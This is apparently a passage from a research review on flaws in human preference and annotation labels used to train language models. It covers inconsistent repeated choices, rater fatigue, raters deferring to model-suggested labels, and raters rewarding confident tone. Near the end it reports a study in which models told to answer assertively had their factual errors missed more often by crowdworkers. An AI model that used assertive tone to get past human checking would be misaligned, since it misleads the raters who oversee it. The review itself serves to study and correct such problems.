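Clayton and colleagues report that none of the 9,472 respondents in their thirteen surveys mentioned seeing a question twice. Most had no particular reason to mention it, so this is only limited evidence that they didn't notice. Only one survey, with 134 respondents, asked people to explain in their own words how they had made the repeated choice. In another survey, Jenke and King asked about memory directly and found that people who said they remembered the first question were no better at recalling their answer than people who said they did not. Memory therefore probably has little effect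 after several similar tables. A rater may find a striking poem easier to recognise than a table, so repeats in preference data should be further apart.

### Many small slips or a few people guessing

Errors also aren't independent if some people make many more of them than others. A consistency of 75% could mean that everyone flips 15% of their choices, or that half the respondents never make a mistake (100% consistency) and the other half click at random (50%). The random clickers would include anyone with a non-attitude.

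The correction gives the wrong answer in the second case. If 60% of recorded choices favour A and half the respondents are guessing, 25 of those 60 percentage points come from the guessers and 35 from everyone else. Among people with a real preference, 35 out of 50, or 70%, therefore prefer A, but the formula gives 64%. In general, when flip rates vary between people and are unrelated to which option they prefer, the formula underestimates the average flip rate and corrects too little.

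Distinguishing these two situations takes several repeated pairs per person. If each rater repeats ten different pairs and half the raters never err, about half will match on all ten. If everyone is 75% consistent on every pair, only about 6% will. The truth is probably in between, and the age differences in the news survey show that people vary in how consistent they are.

A single repeat is also a poor way to screen individual raters, because a rater who guesses will pass it half the time. *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks in Discrete Choice Experiments* (2022) examined four applications and concluded that repeated choices are unreliable for this purpose.

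### Errors that favour one option

The correction to the share works only if flips are unrelated to what people prefer. Suppose raters are evenly split between those who prefer a confident answer A and those who prefer a cautious answer B. A's supporters always choose A, but B's supporters choose A 30% of the time because it sounds more authoritative. A then receives 65% of the choices. Overall consistency is 79%, so the formula gives an estimated flip rate of 12% and a corrected share of about 70%. The true share is 50%, so the correction makes the estimate worse.

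Asking twice cannot reveal this problem. The two answers give only two useful numbers, the share choosing A and the consistency, while the model now has three unknowns: the true share and a separate flip rate for each side. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that errors can be one-sided, for instance when respondents feel social pressure to choose a particular candidate, and that some kinds of error would need a different correction.

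Their evidence that errors do not depend on content comes from comparing different pairs. In the news survey, they measured consistency for each of 48 pairs of articles in two separate samples. Pairs with high consistency in one sample did not reliably have high consistency in the other (correlation 0.23, not statistically significant). Consistency for different types of people, by contrast, correlated at 0.85 between the samples. This supports using one flip rate for many pairs, but it does not show that people who prefer one article in a pair err as often as people who prefer the other.

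### Is a changed answer always an error?

The correction also assumes that each person has one fixed preference and that any departure from it is a mistake. But a person's liking for each option might vary slightly from moment to moment, so two different answers could both be sincere. Clayton and colleagues accept that their correction should not be used if this explains all the inconsistency. They think this is unlikely, partly because people often break the rules of rational choice in experiments.

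Jenke and King tested whether people choose partly at random even when they know which option is better. They told respondents that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better candidate and asked them to vote in four races. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45% of respondents split their votes. Across eight such experiments, about half of respondents did something similar. A common version of this behaviour is probability matching, which means choosing an option about as often as it is likely to be right. The correction works almost unchanged if people behave this way. However, Jenke and King told respondents the odds, so the experiments do not show how much of the inconsistency in ordinary choices comes from this behaviour.

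Jenke and King also found that people changed their answers more often when the two candidates were more alike, as expected if close calls cause some of the inconsistency. About 20% still changed their answers when the candidates differed on all six attributes. The researchers take this as a sign of randomness that close calls cannot explain. However, two candidates who differ on every attribute can still be evenly matched if each is better on three, so some of those choices may also have been close.

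The right figure for a reward model depends on what the model is for. The observed 60% is correct for predicting what raters will click, because they will waver in the same way in future. For estimating how many raters lean towards A, 64% is better, provided the assumptions hold.

### Habits that a repeat can miss

Switching the sides reveals people who always click on the same side, because their two answers go from always matching to never matching. If everyone else is unaffected, the drop in consistency equals the share of people who do this. Clayton and colleagues randomly assigned the switch in three surveys. Consistency was 2 to 3 points lower with the switch according to their appendix, but higher in two of the three surveys according to a footnote in the main paper. Taken at face value, the appendix figures suggest that 2% to 3% of these respondents always clicked on the same side.

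Switching the sides also lets the correction account for the habit of always clicking left. Suppose 10% of people have this habit, everyone else always chooses correctly, and the sides are random. The left-clickers are wrong half the time, so 5% of all choices are wrong. Their answers change when the sides switch, so measured consistency is 90%, and the formula gives a flip rate of 5.3%, close to the actual 5%.

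The test cannot detect a stable bias towards one kind of answer, even with the sides switched. If 30 of 100 raters always choose the longer answer, and the other 70 read both and prefer the shorter one by 42 to 28, the longer answer wins 58 to 42. If all 100 raters repeat their choices, consistency is 100% and the estimated flip rate is zero. The correction then leaves the 58% unchanged, even though most of those who read both answers preferred the shorter one.

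A developer can test for this bias by deliberately varying length, as conjoint experiments vary the attributes of each option. The added text should be worthless, because longer answers often contain more information and raters may have good reason to prefer them. If raters choose an answer more often after the developer pads it with repetition, they are probably rewarding length itself.

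## Rater fatigue over long labelling runs

Asking raters the same question again shows that they contradict themselves, but not why. One possible cause is the length of the work, since a rater may judge hundreds of similar items in a day. If raters tire, they should tend to label an item differently late in a session than they would have early on. Few studies make that comparison directly, and most measure only how labels drift over time.

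### Long surveys and long series of choices

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, varied the stated length of a web survey and the position of its questions. They expected people to answer later questions faster, skip more of them, write less in open answers and give more uniform ratings in grids, and the results largely matched. Revilla and Hoehne (2020), reviewing the literature on survey length, cite the study's finding that people skipped more questions near the end and wrote shorter open answers.

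Other experiments found less damage. In Austria in 2021, researchers gave some people the full European Social Survey, which takes about 50 minutes, and others a 35-minute version. According to *Surely Shorter is Better?*, the clearest difference was a slight one in response rates.

Six conjoint surveys from 2015 are a closer parallel to preference labelling. About 6,500 Americans each chose between two hypothetical presidential candidates 30 times in a row. Every pairing showed the candidates' party and education, so the researchers could check whether these facts still swayed people at the end. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, party shifted a candidate's chance of being chosen by 26 percentage points in the first choice, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth. Education shifted it by 19, 15 and 14 points. A separate commercial panel gave similar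 results.

Most of the decline therefore came after a single choice, which is too soon for fatigue. The rest of the decline implies only a small rise in random errors. If a share t of choices are flipped at random, an effect is multiplied by 1 − 2t. Suppose t was 14.6% at the second choice, which corresponds to 75% consistency. By the thirtieth choice, t would then have risen to about 17% based on the later fall in the effect of education, or about 15% based on the fall for party. Both falls are small enough to be chance.

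These respondents were used to online surveys and familiar with the subject. Two long chatbot answers contain far more text than a table of a candidate's attributes, and a rater may spend hours comparing such answers. The survey results make it unlikely that people stop paying attention after a couple of dozen choices, but they don't rule out a decline after two hundred.

### Fifty tweets in a row

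In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) looked for such a decline in the hate speech experiment from *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), which compared five screen designs. The 908 raters were Americans recruited through Prolific, an online panel. Each was assigned 50 tweets and decided whether each one contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. The 3,000 tweets were split into 60 batches, and about 15 people labelled each batch, three for each design. In two of the designs, raters labelled the whole batch for hate speech or offensive language, then went through it again for the other.

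Raters applied the hate speech and offensive language labels less often as they went on. In a straight-line fit, the labelling rate fell between the first and fiftieth tweets by about 2.8 percentage points for hate speech and 4.5 points for offensive language. Raters called about 30% of tweets hateful and 56% offensive overall, so a tweet shown last received a little under a tenth fewer of each label than it would have if shown first. The slope was negative for both labels in all five designs, but only five of the ten slopes were statistically significant.

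Fatigue could produce this pattern if tired raters find it easier to let a tweet pass, but so could experience or the contrast with earlier tweets. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to show the same tweet early to some raters and late to others. Here the order within each batch was random, but all 15 raters who labelled a batch saw the same order, so the tweet in position 40 always followed the same 39 tweets.

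The fixed order also makes chance a more serious explanation than it first appears. The 60 tweets at position 50 are different from the 60 at position 1, and may just be less hateful. The published standard errors are the size one would expect if all 44,550 labels were independent, but the labels for a given tweet are correlated, because a vicious tweet tends to get a "yes" from most of its 15 raters. If the correlation between two raters' labels for the same tweet is r, the standard error should be larger by a factor of about √(1 + 14r), which is 2.3 when r is 0.3. The slope for hate speech would then be 1.7 standard errors from zero, short of the usual threshold of about 2, and the slope for offensive language would be 2.5 standard errors from zero. The slopes remained when Beck and colleagues adjusted for rater, batch and design, but they could not adjust for the tweet because each tweet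 stayed in one position. They acknowledge that the fixed order prevents them from testing the causes, and that a failure of randomisation could explain the slopes.

The two designs with separate passes allow a better comparison. One group judged hate speech first and offensive language second, and the other group did the reverse, with the same tweets in the same order. The difference between a first and a second pass therefore can't come from the tweets. These are the rates from the fitted lines:

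| Label | Pass | First tweet | Fiftieth tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | First | 34% | 33% |
| Hate speech | Second | 35% | 29% |
| Offensive language | First | 60% | 57% |
| Offensive language | Second | 55% | 54% |

Raters who had already made 50 judgements started five points lower for offensive language, as we would expect if they were tired. They started no lower for hate speech, but declined faster. Kern and colleagues suggested that fatigue might be one reason why models performed worse when tested on the offensive language labels from the second pass. However, these raters had also just judged every tweet for hate speech, and someone who has already decided that a tweet isn't hateful may be less likely to call it offensive, even if they aren't tired.

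A similar pattern appears in *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026), where people reviewed machine-written sentences for a test of stereotypes about Ukrainian veterans and displaced people. Reviewers rejected fewer sentences later in a session. That trend partly reflects which people chose to work long sessions, but all six reviewers with at least 40 reviews also rejected less often after their twentieth item than before it. If each reviewer were equally likely to go either way, all six would do this one time in 64. In both tasks, people flagged fewer problems as they went on. This meant saying "no" more often for the tweets but approving more often for the stereotypes, so a general habit of agreeing can't explain both.

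### Three students and 3,565 tweets

The sharpest decline comes from a much longer project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) describe three undergraduates who labelled 3,565 tweets in their mother tongue, Setswana, a southern African language. The students marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After 65 practice tweets, they worked through seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May.

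Agreement between the three raters fell from a kappa of 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last, on a scale where 100 is perfect. This version of kappa assumes that random raters would choose each of the five labels equally often, and so agree 20% of the time. A kappa of 92 means that two raters gave the same label to about 94% of the tweets, and a kappa of 60 means that they agreed on about 68%. More than half of the fall happened between the fourth batch and the fifth, when kappa dropped from 82 to 64.

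Harder tweets don't seem to be the reason. Agreement was the same whether or not software had ranked Setswana as the tweet's most likely language, and only slightly lower for long tweets than for short ones. Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, which is hard to tell when people complain indirectly or ironically.

Abdulmumin and colleagues also found that raters became more likely to give the same label several times in a row as the project went on. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the practice tweets to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two raters and weaker for the third. The researchers call this "autopilot", meaning that the raters had begun repeating labels without thinking.

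Runs also occur by chance, and their length depends on how common each label is. If a rater judges each tweet separately and the tweets come in random order, the average run is

1 / (1 − the sum of the squared label shares)

In the final dataset, 15% of tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If tweets appear in random order, two consecutive tweets have about a 38% chance of sharing a label, which gives an average run of 1.6 tweets. A careful rater would therefore produce runs almost as long as those in the late batches. If the mix changed to 10% positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral, the expected run would rise to 1.85, even with an attentive rater. The mix could change because the tweets were different or because the rater had started to call borderline complaints neutral.

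Researchers can check for this by shuffling each rater's labels within a batch and measuring the runs again. If the runs are longer in the real order, each label depends on the one before, but that would not prove fatigue. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found in three datasets that the label for one item affected the label for the next, sometimes making a repeat more likely and sometimes less.

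Speed was unrelated to agreement. The typical gap between a rater's labels fell from about 20 seconds in practice to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement hardly changed. Raters also took about as long on tweets where all three agreed as on tweets where they split. Rushing therefore does not explain the decline in agreement, although raters could have paid less attention without speeding up.

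### Agreement that looks too good

The strongest predictor of agreement was how close in time the three raters had labelled a tweet. The last column shows kappa converted into the share of tweets on which two raters agreed.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
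| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy levels and similar ideas about borderline cases. They recommend short windows in which everyone labels the same batch. But the timing was closely tied to the stage of the project. Raters were on average less than a day apart in the first two batches and more than 20 days apart by the seventh. A batch with two-thirds of its tweets in the top row and one-third in the next two rows would have a kappa of 0.92, the same as the first batch. A batch entirely in the bottom row would have a kappa of 0.65. Timing could account for most of the decline, but so could anything else that changed between March and May.

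The top row is itself suspicious. The raters each labelled a tweet every 10 or 20 seconds, so for all three to label the same tweet within a minute, they had to stay within a few tweets of each other. They did this for 901 tweets, a quarter of the dataset, which suggests they sat down to work together. The paper says they labelled independently and could not see each other's labels, but they could still have discussed the tweets if they were in the same room.

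The pattern in the table also fits discussion between raters better than tiredness or shifting standards. Tiredness and standards should change gradually, so raters ten minutes apart should agree almost as well as raters one minute apart. Instead, agreement drops sharply after the first minute and is then the same whether the gap is a few minutes or several hours. This doesn't prove that the raters conferred, because the group of 120 tweets is small and the tweets in different rows come mostly from different batches. If they did confer, the early figure was inflated, and part of the "decline" occurred because raters went from working together to working separately. The later agreement would be the better measure of how clear the labels are. Abdulmumin and colleagues have released the timestamps, so others can compare short and long gaps within the same batch.

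University deadlines are another possible explanation. The fifth batch, where agreement dropped most, coincided with the end of a teaching quarter, and the seventh ran into preparation for the end of the semester. Students busy with coursework may label less carefully and spread the work over more days. That would be a real loss of quality, but one caused by their other commitments, so giving them fewer tweets might not fix it.

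No one labelled an early tweet again at the end, so we can't tell whether any individual rater became less consistent or whether three consistent raters began to disagree more with each other.

### Raters who stayed steady

Much larger datasets show little decline. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) followed thousands of Mechanical Turk workers who produced nearly nine million image descriptions, questions and checks over several months. It focused on those who had completed at least 100 tasks, which takes five hours or more, and compared the start of each worker's time on a task with the end.

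Accuracy fell only slightly, from 97.9% to 96.6% for image descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers. On yes/no checks of other workers' answers, agreement with the majority rose from 88.1% to 89.0%, while the time per check fell by about a quarter. But workers became more repetitive. The share of distinct two-word phrases in their questions and answers fell from 61% to 54%, and a few workers eventually wrote phrases generic enough to fit almost any picture.

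Hata and colleagues tested whether workers do just enough to get paid by randomly assigning 1,134 people to a task that required either 70% or 96% accuracy on hidden test items. Some could see their score and others could not. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group, with no significant differences. The strict standard did change who stayed, as 200 of the 267 people who faced it and could see their score stopped once they fell below 96%.

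This is good evidence against a slow decline over weeks, but weaker evidence about fatigue within a single long session. Hata and colleagues placed each task on a scale from the worker's first to the worker's last, so every stretch of that scale mixes the beginnings and ends of many sittings. A worker who tired every evening and recovered every morning would look steady. Workers could also stop whenever they liked, so those who tired easily may never have reached 100 tasks. The tasks also had right answers, and checking whether zebras have stripes takes less thought than deciding which of two essays gives better advice.

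In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied a judgement closer to a preference. Two of the researchers read 1,000 sentences containing "rather than", mostly from papers on language technology, and marked whether each use annoyed them. Each rater saw the sentences in a different random order. To measure drift, the team later showed each rater 80 early sentences again without telling them.

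One rater gave 61 of the 80 (76%) the same label, and the other gave 67 (84%). These rates are less impressive because both raters found most uses acceptable, and their published agreement with each other implies that about 68% of labels would match by chance. But there was no sign of steady decline. The first rater's share of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the work. The second rater marked 5.6% of the uses in 2026 papers as annoying in one batch and 10% in the next, labelled on a different day, but the rate was flat within each batch.

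A jump between days with no drift within each day looks like a change of standard. The team had analysed the first batch before anyone labelled the second, and both raters expected recent papers to annoy them more. The first rater also reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase with practice. Changing standards could also explain the Setswana results, since raters whose standards shift from day to day will agree less when they work on different days, even if none of them is tired.

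### The missing evidence on preference labels

None of these studies followed people choosing between chatbot answers, but Du (2025) reports a decline on that task in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*. The paper compared three ways of recording a preference: a plain choice, a five-point scale, and sliders for rating support, opposition and doubt separately. Quality reportedly fell by 0.08 per hour with plain choices, 0.06 with the scale and 0.03 with the sliders.

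These figures are weak evidence. Du never defines the "quality" that was falling. Each method had only five raters, so one careless person could account for the difference between methods, and the paper reports neither a significance test nor a randomised item order. The decline is also hard to interpret because the paper does not say how long the sessions were. Each group judged 3,000 pairs, which would take one person almost 38 hours at the reported 45 seconds per plain choice. A measure that starts at 1 and loses 0.08 an hour would reach zero in less than 13 hours, so quality must have recovered between sessions.

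Other studies repeat preference judgements without testing for fatigue. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged 75 pairs of chatbot answers after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Weak preferences explain much of this inconsistency. The study didn't compare pairs from early and late in a session, so it can't show whether the time spent labelling contributed.

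Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stress and distress may matter as well as tiredness. Reporters and researchers have documented psychological strain among people who screen violent and abusive content. Some of these workers may also compare chatbot answers, and some comparisons involve prompts about abuse or self-harm. They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation and delay any advice.

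Such a shift would be a directional error. Let f be the share of labels from raters in the altered state and δ the change in their chance of choosing the comforting answer. The overall share of labels favouring that answer moves by f × δ. If 20% of labels come from affected raters and their choices shift by 15 percentage points towards the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47. In the Bradley–Terry model, this raises the comforting answer's score by 0.12 relative to the other. Training then multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point. With λ at 1 the odds rise by 13%, and with λ at 0.1 they more than triple.

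Nobody has measured f or δ, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence from preference raters. Their most direct prediction is that raters will increasingly favour validating answers as their exposure to distressing content grows. Testing this requires records of who labelled what and when, which developers generally keep private. The hypothesis becomes less plausible if preferences stay stable over time after controlling for topic, model version and instructions.

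The paper also proposes tests on finished models, such as checking whether they are unusually validating when a user is in distress but not on neutral questions. These tests are weaker, because a developer who told raters to reward warmth towards distressed users would get the same result from rested raters.

A developer could test for ordinary fatigue with existing raters. Each rater would see the pairs in a different random order, so that every pair came early for some people and late for others. Some pairs would appear twice in the first hour and others twice in the last, with the two answers switching sides the second time. Detecting a fall in consistency from 77% to 72% would take about 1,200 repeated pairs in each of those hours, or 120 raters repeating ten pairs each, and somewhat more if raters differ a lot. The developer should also check whether raters choose the longer or more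 confident answer more often as the session goes on, because raters who did this could still be consistent on the repeated pairs.

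## Accepting labels that a model suggests

In pre-labelling, a model proposes a label and a person confirms or corrects it. A slide by Eckman and colleagues shows a typical task. The rater sees a table of a company's emissions next to the sentence "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 523, according to the AI", and has to judge whether the sentence is correct. The table gives 533, but a rater who doesn't look closely may still click "correct".

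Reviewing a suggested label is the labelling task closest to an agree/disagree question, so people who habitually agree with survey statements may also approve whatever a model suggests. Laziness has the same effect, because confirming takes one click and correcting usually takes more work. If the final label matches the suggestion, the rater may have reached the same view independently or accepted the label because it was already there.

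### Checking figures "according to the AI"

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave the emissions task to 2,784 US residents on Prolific. Each person checked ten suggestions. The researchers wrote these themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar reports. They varied three things at random:

- **Effort.** Half the raters had to type the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The others only had to mark it as wrong.
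- **First impressions.** The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- **Pay.** Half the raters could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven suggestions, four of which were wrong. Raters accepted 18% of suggestions with a wrong digit and about 23% of those that gave a figure from the wrong year or emissions category. They accepted 69% of suggestions that broke the task's definitions, which required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company. If the four errors were one each of digit, year, category and definition, raters accepted about a third of the wrong suggestions overall.

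Confusion may explain the 69% better than deference does. For one table the suggestion was right, but recognising this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Raters who were simply deferring would have accepted the suggestion, but only 21% did. The experiment had no group working without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the same mistakes raters would have made alone.

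Raters who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for who the raters were and how long they took. Accuracy is a poor measure here because it depends on how often the model is right. If nearly every suggestion is correct, discouraging raters from rejecting suggestions will raise accuracy even though they miss more of the errors. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting takes no extra effort.

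The bonus made no clear difference. Raters whose first three suggested figures were wrong were not clearly better at catching later errors. They may have been checking every figure carefully anyway, or they may have missed the early errors and so had no reason to become suspicious.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the raters completed a survey about their attitudes to AI. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but in an earlier regression on the same experiment, reported in Beck (2025), *Improving Annotation Quality*, the difference was larger for speed. By that estimate, if a rater would accept 30% of wrong suggestions, a similar rater with a more favourable view of AI would accept about 37%, and a similar rater among the fastest quarter would accept about 44%. Neither attitudes nor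 speed was randomly assigned, so these differences may have other causes.

### Suggestions on subjective labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a task where the right answer is often debatable, unlike with emissions figures. At least 350 online workers read excerpts from community conversations and marked their themes. In the main experiment, the excerpts came from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and raters chose from 20 possible themes. Five people labelled each of the 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some raters saw no suggestions, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

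A majority of raters chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had proposed when they did not see its suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they did, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. The share that all five raters chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the suggestions were already highlighted.

The shift changed what the data appeared to show about the community. Without suggestions, the majority found four excerpts in which people said they had based vaccine decisions on data. With text suggestions, it found 19, and the theme went from the rarest personal motivation to tied for second most common.

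Majority voting can magnify this influence. Suppose each of five raters independently has a 45% chance of choosing a proposed theme. A majority will then choose it 41% of the time. If the suggestion raises each rater's chance to 70%, a majority will choose it 84% of the time. The 25-point increase in each rater's chance more than doubles the share of suggestions that pass the vote, roughly as in the experiment. Voting cancels errors that raters make independently, but not a bias they share because they all saw the same suggestion.

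The raters may have been right to change their minds. With 20 themes to consider, people overlook some, and a suggestion can remind them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling speakers' characteristics in several languages, found that raters doing routine work were usually correct when they applied a label but often missed about half the cases where it belonged. In one Italian example, a speaker complained that a dish didn't look vegetarian, and a model applied the "vegetarian" label that raters had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent correct answers, so their experiment measures how much suggestions changed the labels but not whether the labels became more accurate.

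Suggestions can also give people a bias they did not show before. Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés with suggestions from simulated AI systems that favoured candidates of certain races. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), people showed little bias without suggestions, but followed the AI's picks about 90% of the time when its bias was severe.

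Choosing a candidate is similar to choosing between two chatbot answers. Suppose raters would split evenly between a longer and a shorter answer, but a tool always suggests the longer one, and raters accept 30% of its suggestions without reading. The longer answer then wins 65% of the labels. In the Bradley–Terry model, this directional error puts the longer answer's score 0.62 above the other's, although the raters had no overall preference for it.

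### Why agreement overstates a model's quality

Developers might take a low rate of corrections as evidence that a model labels well. Suppose a model labels 100 items and gets 40 wrong. A rater checks a random 50, finds the 20 errors among them and corrects them all, then accepts the other 50 without looking. The final labels match the model's on 80 items, so the model seems to be 80% accurate when it is actually 60% accurate. More generally, if e is the share of suggestions that are wrong and c is the share that the rater checks:

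recorded agreement = 1 − c × e

true accuracy = 1 − e

The less the rater checks, the better the model looks. With no checking at all, agreement is 100% however bad the suggestions are.

A high kappa between raters on pre-labelled data can likewise mean that they are careful or that they aren't reading the items. If a second rater independently checks a random half of the same items, the two will agree on 80, including 10 where both accepted the same error. If neither checks anything, they will agree on all 100.

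Schroeder and colleagues measured how much this can inflate a model's score. They used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed labels and wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its text suggestions. For one theme, health education by community organisations, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Part of the overall rise may reflect better human labels, but GPT-4's output was the same in both comparisons.

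Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, separated real improvement from inflation more carefully. They used two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. For each of 360 sentences, one person marked the structure from scratch and a second reviewed the result. Two other people each corrected the output of a different parser. This produced three sets of "correct" answers for the same sentences, and the researchers scored both parsers against each set:

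| How people made the answer set | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling from scratch | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Correcting Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Correcting RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against labels made from scratch, but each scored clearly higher than the other against labels derived from its own output. A developer who compared them on either set of derived labels would choose the wrong winner, or at least see a difference that isn't there. This happened even though the raters were students with months of training and practice, and they had to actively approve or correct the labels for every word.

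A fifth person then judged the places where the answer sets differed, without knowing which was which. These judges preferred the from-scratch answer in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the kind of label. They preferred it in 74% to 85% of cases when the reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser proposed, but were close to evenly split when both parsers had proposed the same answer. So some departures from the from-scratch labels were reasonable alternatives, while many of those that only one parser proposed were mistakes the reviewer had let through.

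### When suggestions help

Pre-labelling can save time when the model is good. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, had four people mark the grammar of Czech sentences, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting a parser's output. Correcting the parser's output was faster and, with no other aids, did not reduce accuracy, which was 94.5% with the parser's suggestions and 94.3% without them.

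The Czech parser was much better suited to its material than the English parsers in Berzak and colleagues' study, which may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. The Czech parser was about 91% accurate on similar text before anyone corrected its output, whereas the English parsers scored 82% on essays by language learners. A more accurate parser leaves fewer errors for an inattentive rater to miss. If raters overlook half the errors, 4.5% of the labels remain wrong with a 91% accurate model, compared with 9% with an 82% accurate one.

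Suggestions do not always save time. Schroeder and colleagues found that raters took 54 seconds per excerpt when working alone and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Raters who saw suggestions felt more confident. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as those working alone, so the checks would not have revealed how much the suggestions had changed their labels.

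Records of what raters edit are more informative. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) asked 18 volunteers to mark events in surveillance videos and label each one normal or abnormal. A model's suggestions cut the average time by 23% and raised agreement between raters. But the volunteers accepted only 24% of the suggested events unchanged, and changed the normal/abnormal label on 32%. With suggestions, they agreed more closely on when events began and ended, but the variety of labels hardly changed.

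The volunteers adjusted, split and merged the suggested events, which is a better result than if they had left them untouched. But they never deleted one, so they may still have deferred to the model on where something was happening and changed only the details.

### Separating agreement from acceptance

A developer can measure how much suggestions influence raters by hiding them on a random share of items. In the earlier example, a careful rater would match the model on 60% of items without suggestions and 80% with them, so showing the suggestions raises agreement by 20 points. If suggestions were hidden on 400 items, the standard error of the 60% would be about 2.4 points, small enough to detect a difference of this size.

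The 60% is the model's true accuracy only if raters working alone make no mistakes. If they are right 90% of the time and rarely make the same errors as the model, they will agree with a model that is 60% accurate on only about 54% of items. Hiding the suggestions removes the inflation but can make the model look worse than it is, so a developer also needs experts to settle a sample of the disagreements.

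The other approach is to plant suggestions that the developer knows to be wrong and count how many raters catch. Suppose raters reject a share r of ordinary suggestions, a share d of the planted errors, and a share o of suggestions known to be right. The share of ordinary suggestions that are wrong is then:

e = (r − o) / (d − o)

If raters reject 23% of ordinary suggestions, 50% of planted errors and 5% of correct suggestions, the estimated share of ordinary suggestions that are wrong is (23 − 5)/(50 − 5), or 40%. Using the raw rejection rate as the estimate would give only 23%.

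The planted errors must be as hard to spot as the real ones, or the formula will misestimate how many suggestions are wrong. In Beck and colleagues' results, raters caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of broken definitions. Suppose raters reject 10% of ordinary suggestions and never reject a correct one. If the developer plants wrong digits, the formula gives an error rate of 12%. But if the model's real mistakes are broken definitions, the true rate is 32%. It is safer to plant mistakes that the model has made and experts have confirmed. The developer also has to remove the planted labels before training on the data.

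In a third design, used in *WhoSaidIt*, raters give their own label before seeing the model's suggestion. The first label is then independent, and a developer can see every case where the suggestion changed a rater's mind. This loses most of the time saved by pre-labelling, but the suggestion can still catch what the rater overlooked, which is its main benefit for subjective work. For preference labels, the rater would choose between A and B before seeing which one the model suggests, then choose again, and the developer would store both choices.

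## Rating confident answers too highly

A confident answer can influence raters much as a suggested label can. If an answer sounds expert, a rater has a reason to skip checking it and may then reward its tone instead of its content. This error favors confident answers, so collecting more labels will not cancel it.

### Factual errors in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, changed the tone of chatbot answers to see whether people would miss more mistakes. Five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" for some answers, and to be cautious and uncertain, or to use simple or complex language, for others. The rest had no such instruction.

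Crowdworkers on Prolific judged 1,500 of these answers. One group marked specific errors and was told to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia, while a separate group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. The three researchers then checked 300 answers themselves, about 60 for each kind of instruction, and treated their own judgements as the "expert" ones. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

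| Instruction on tone | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

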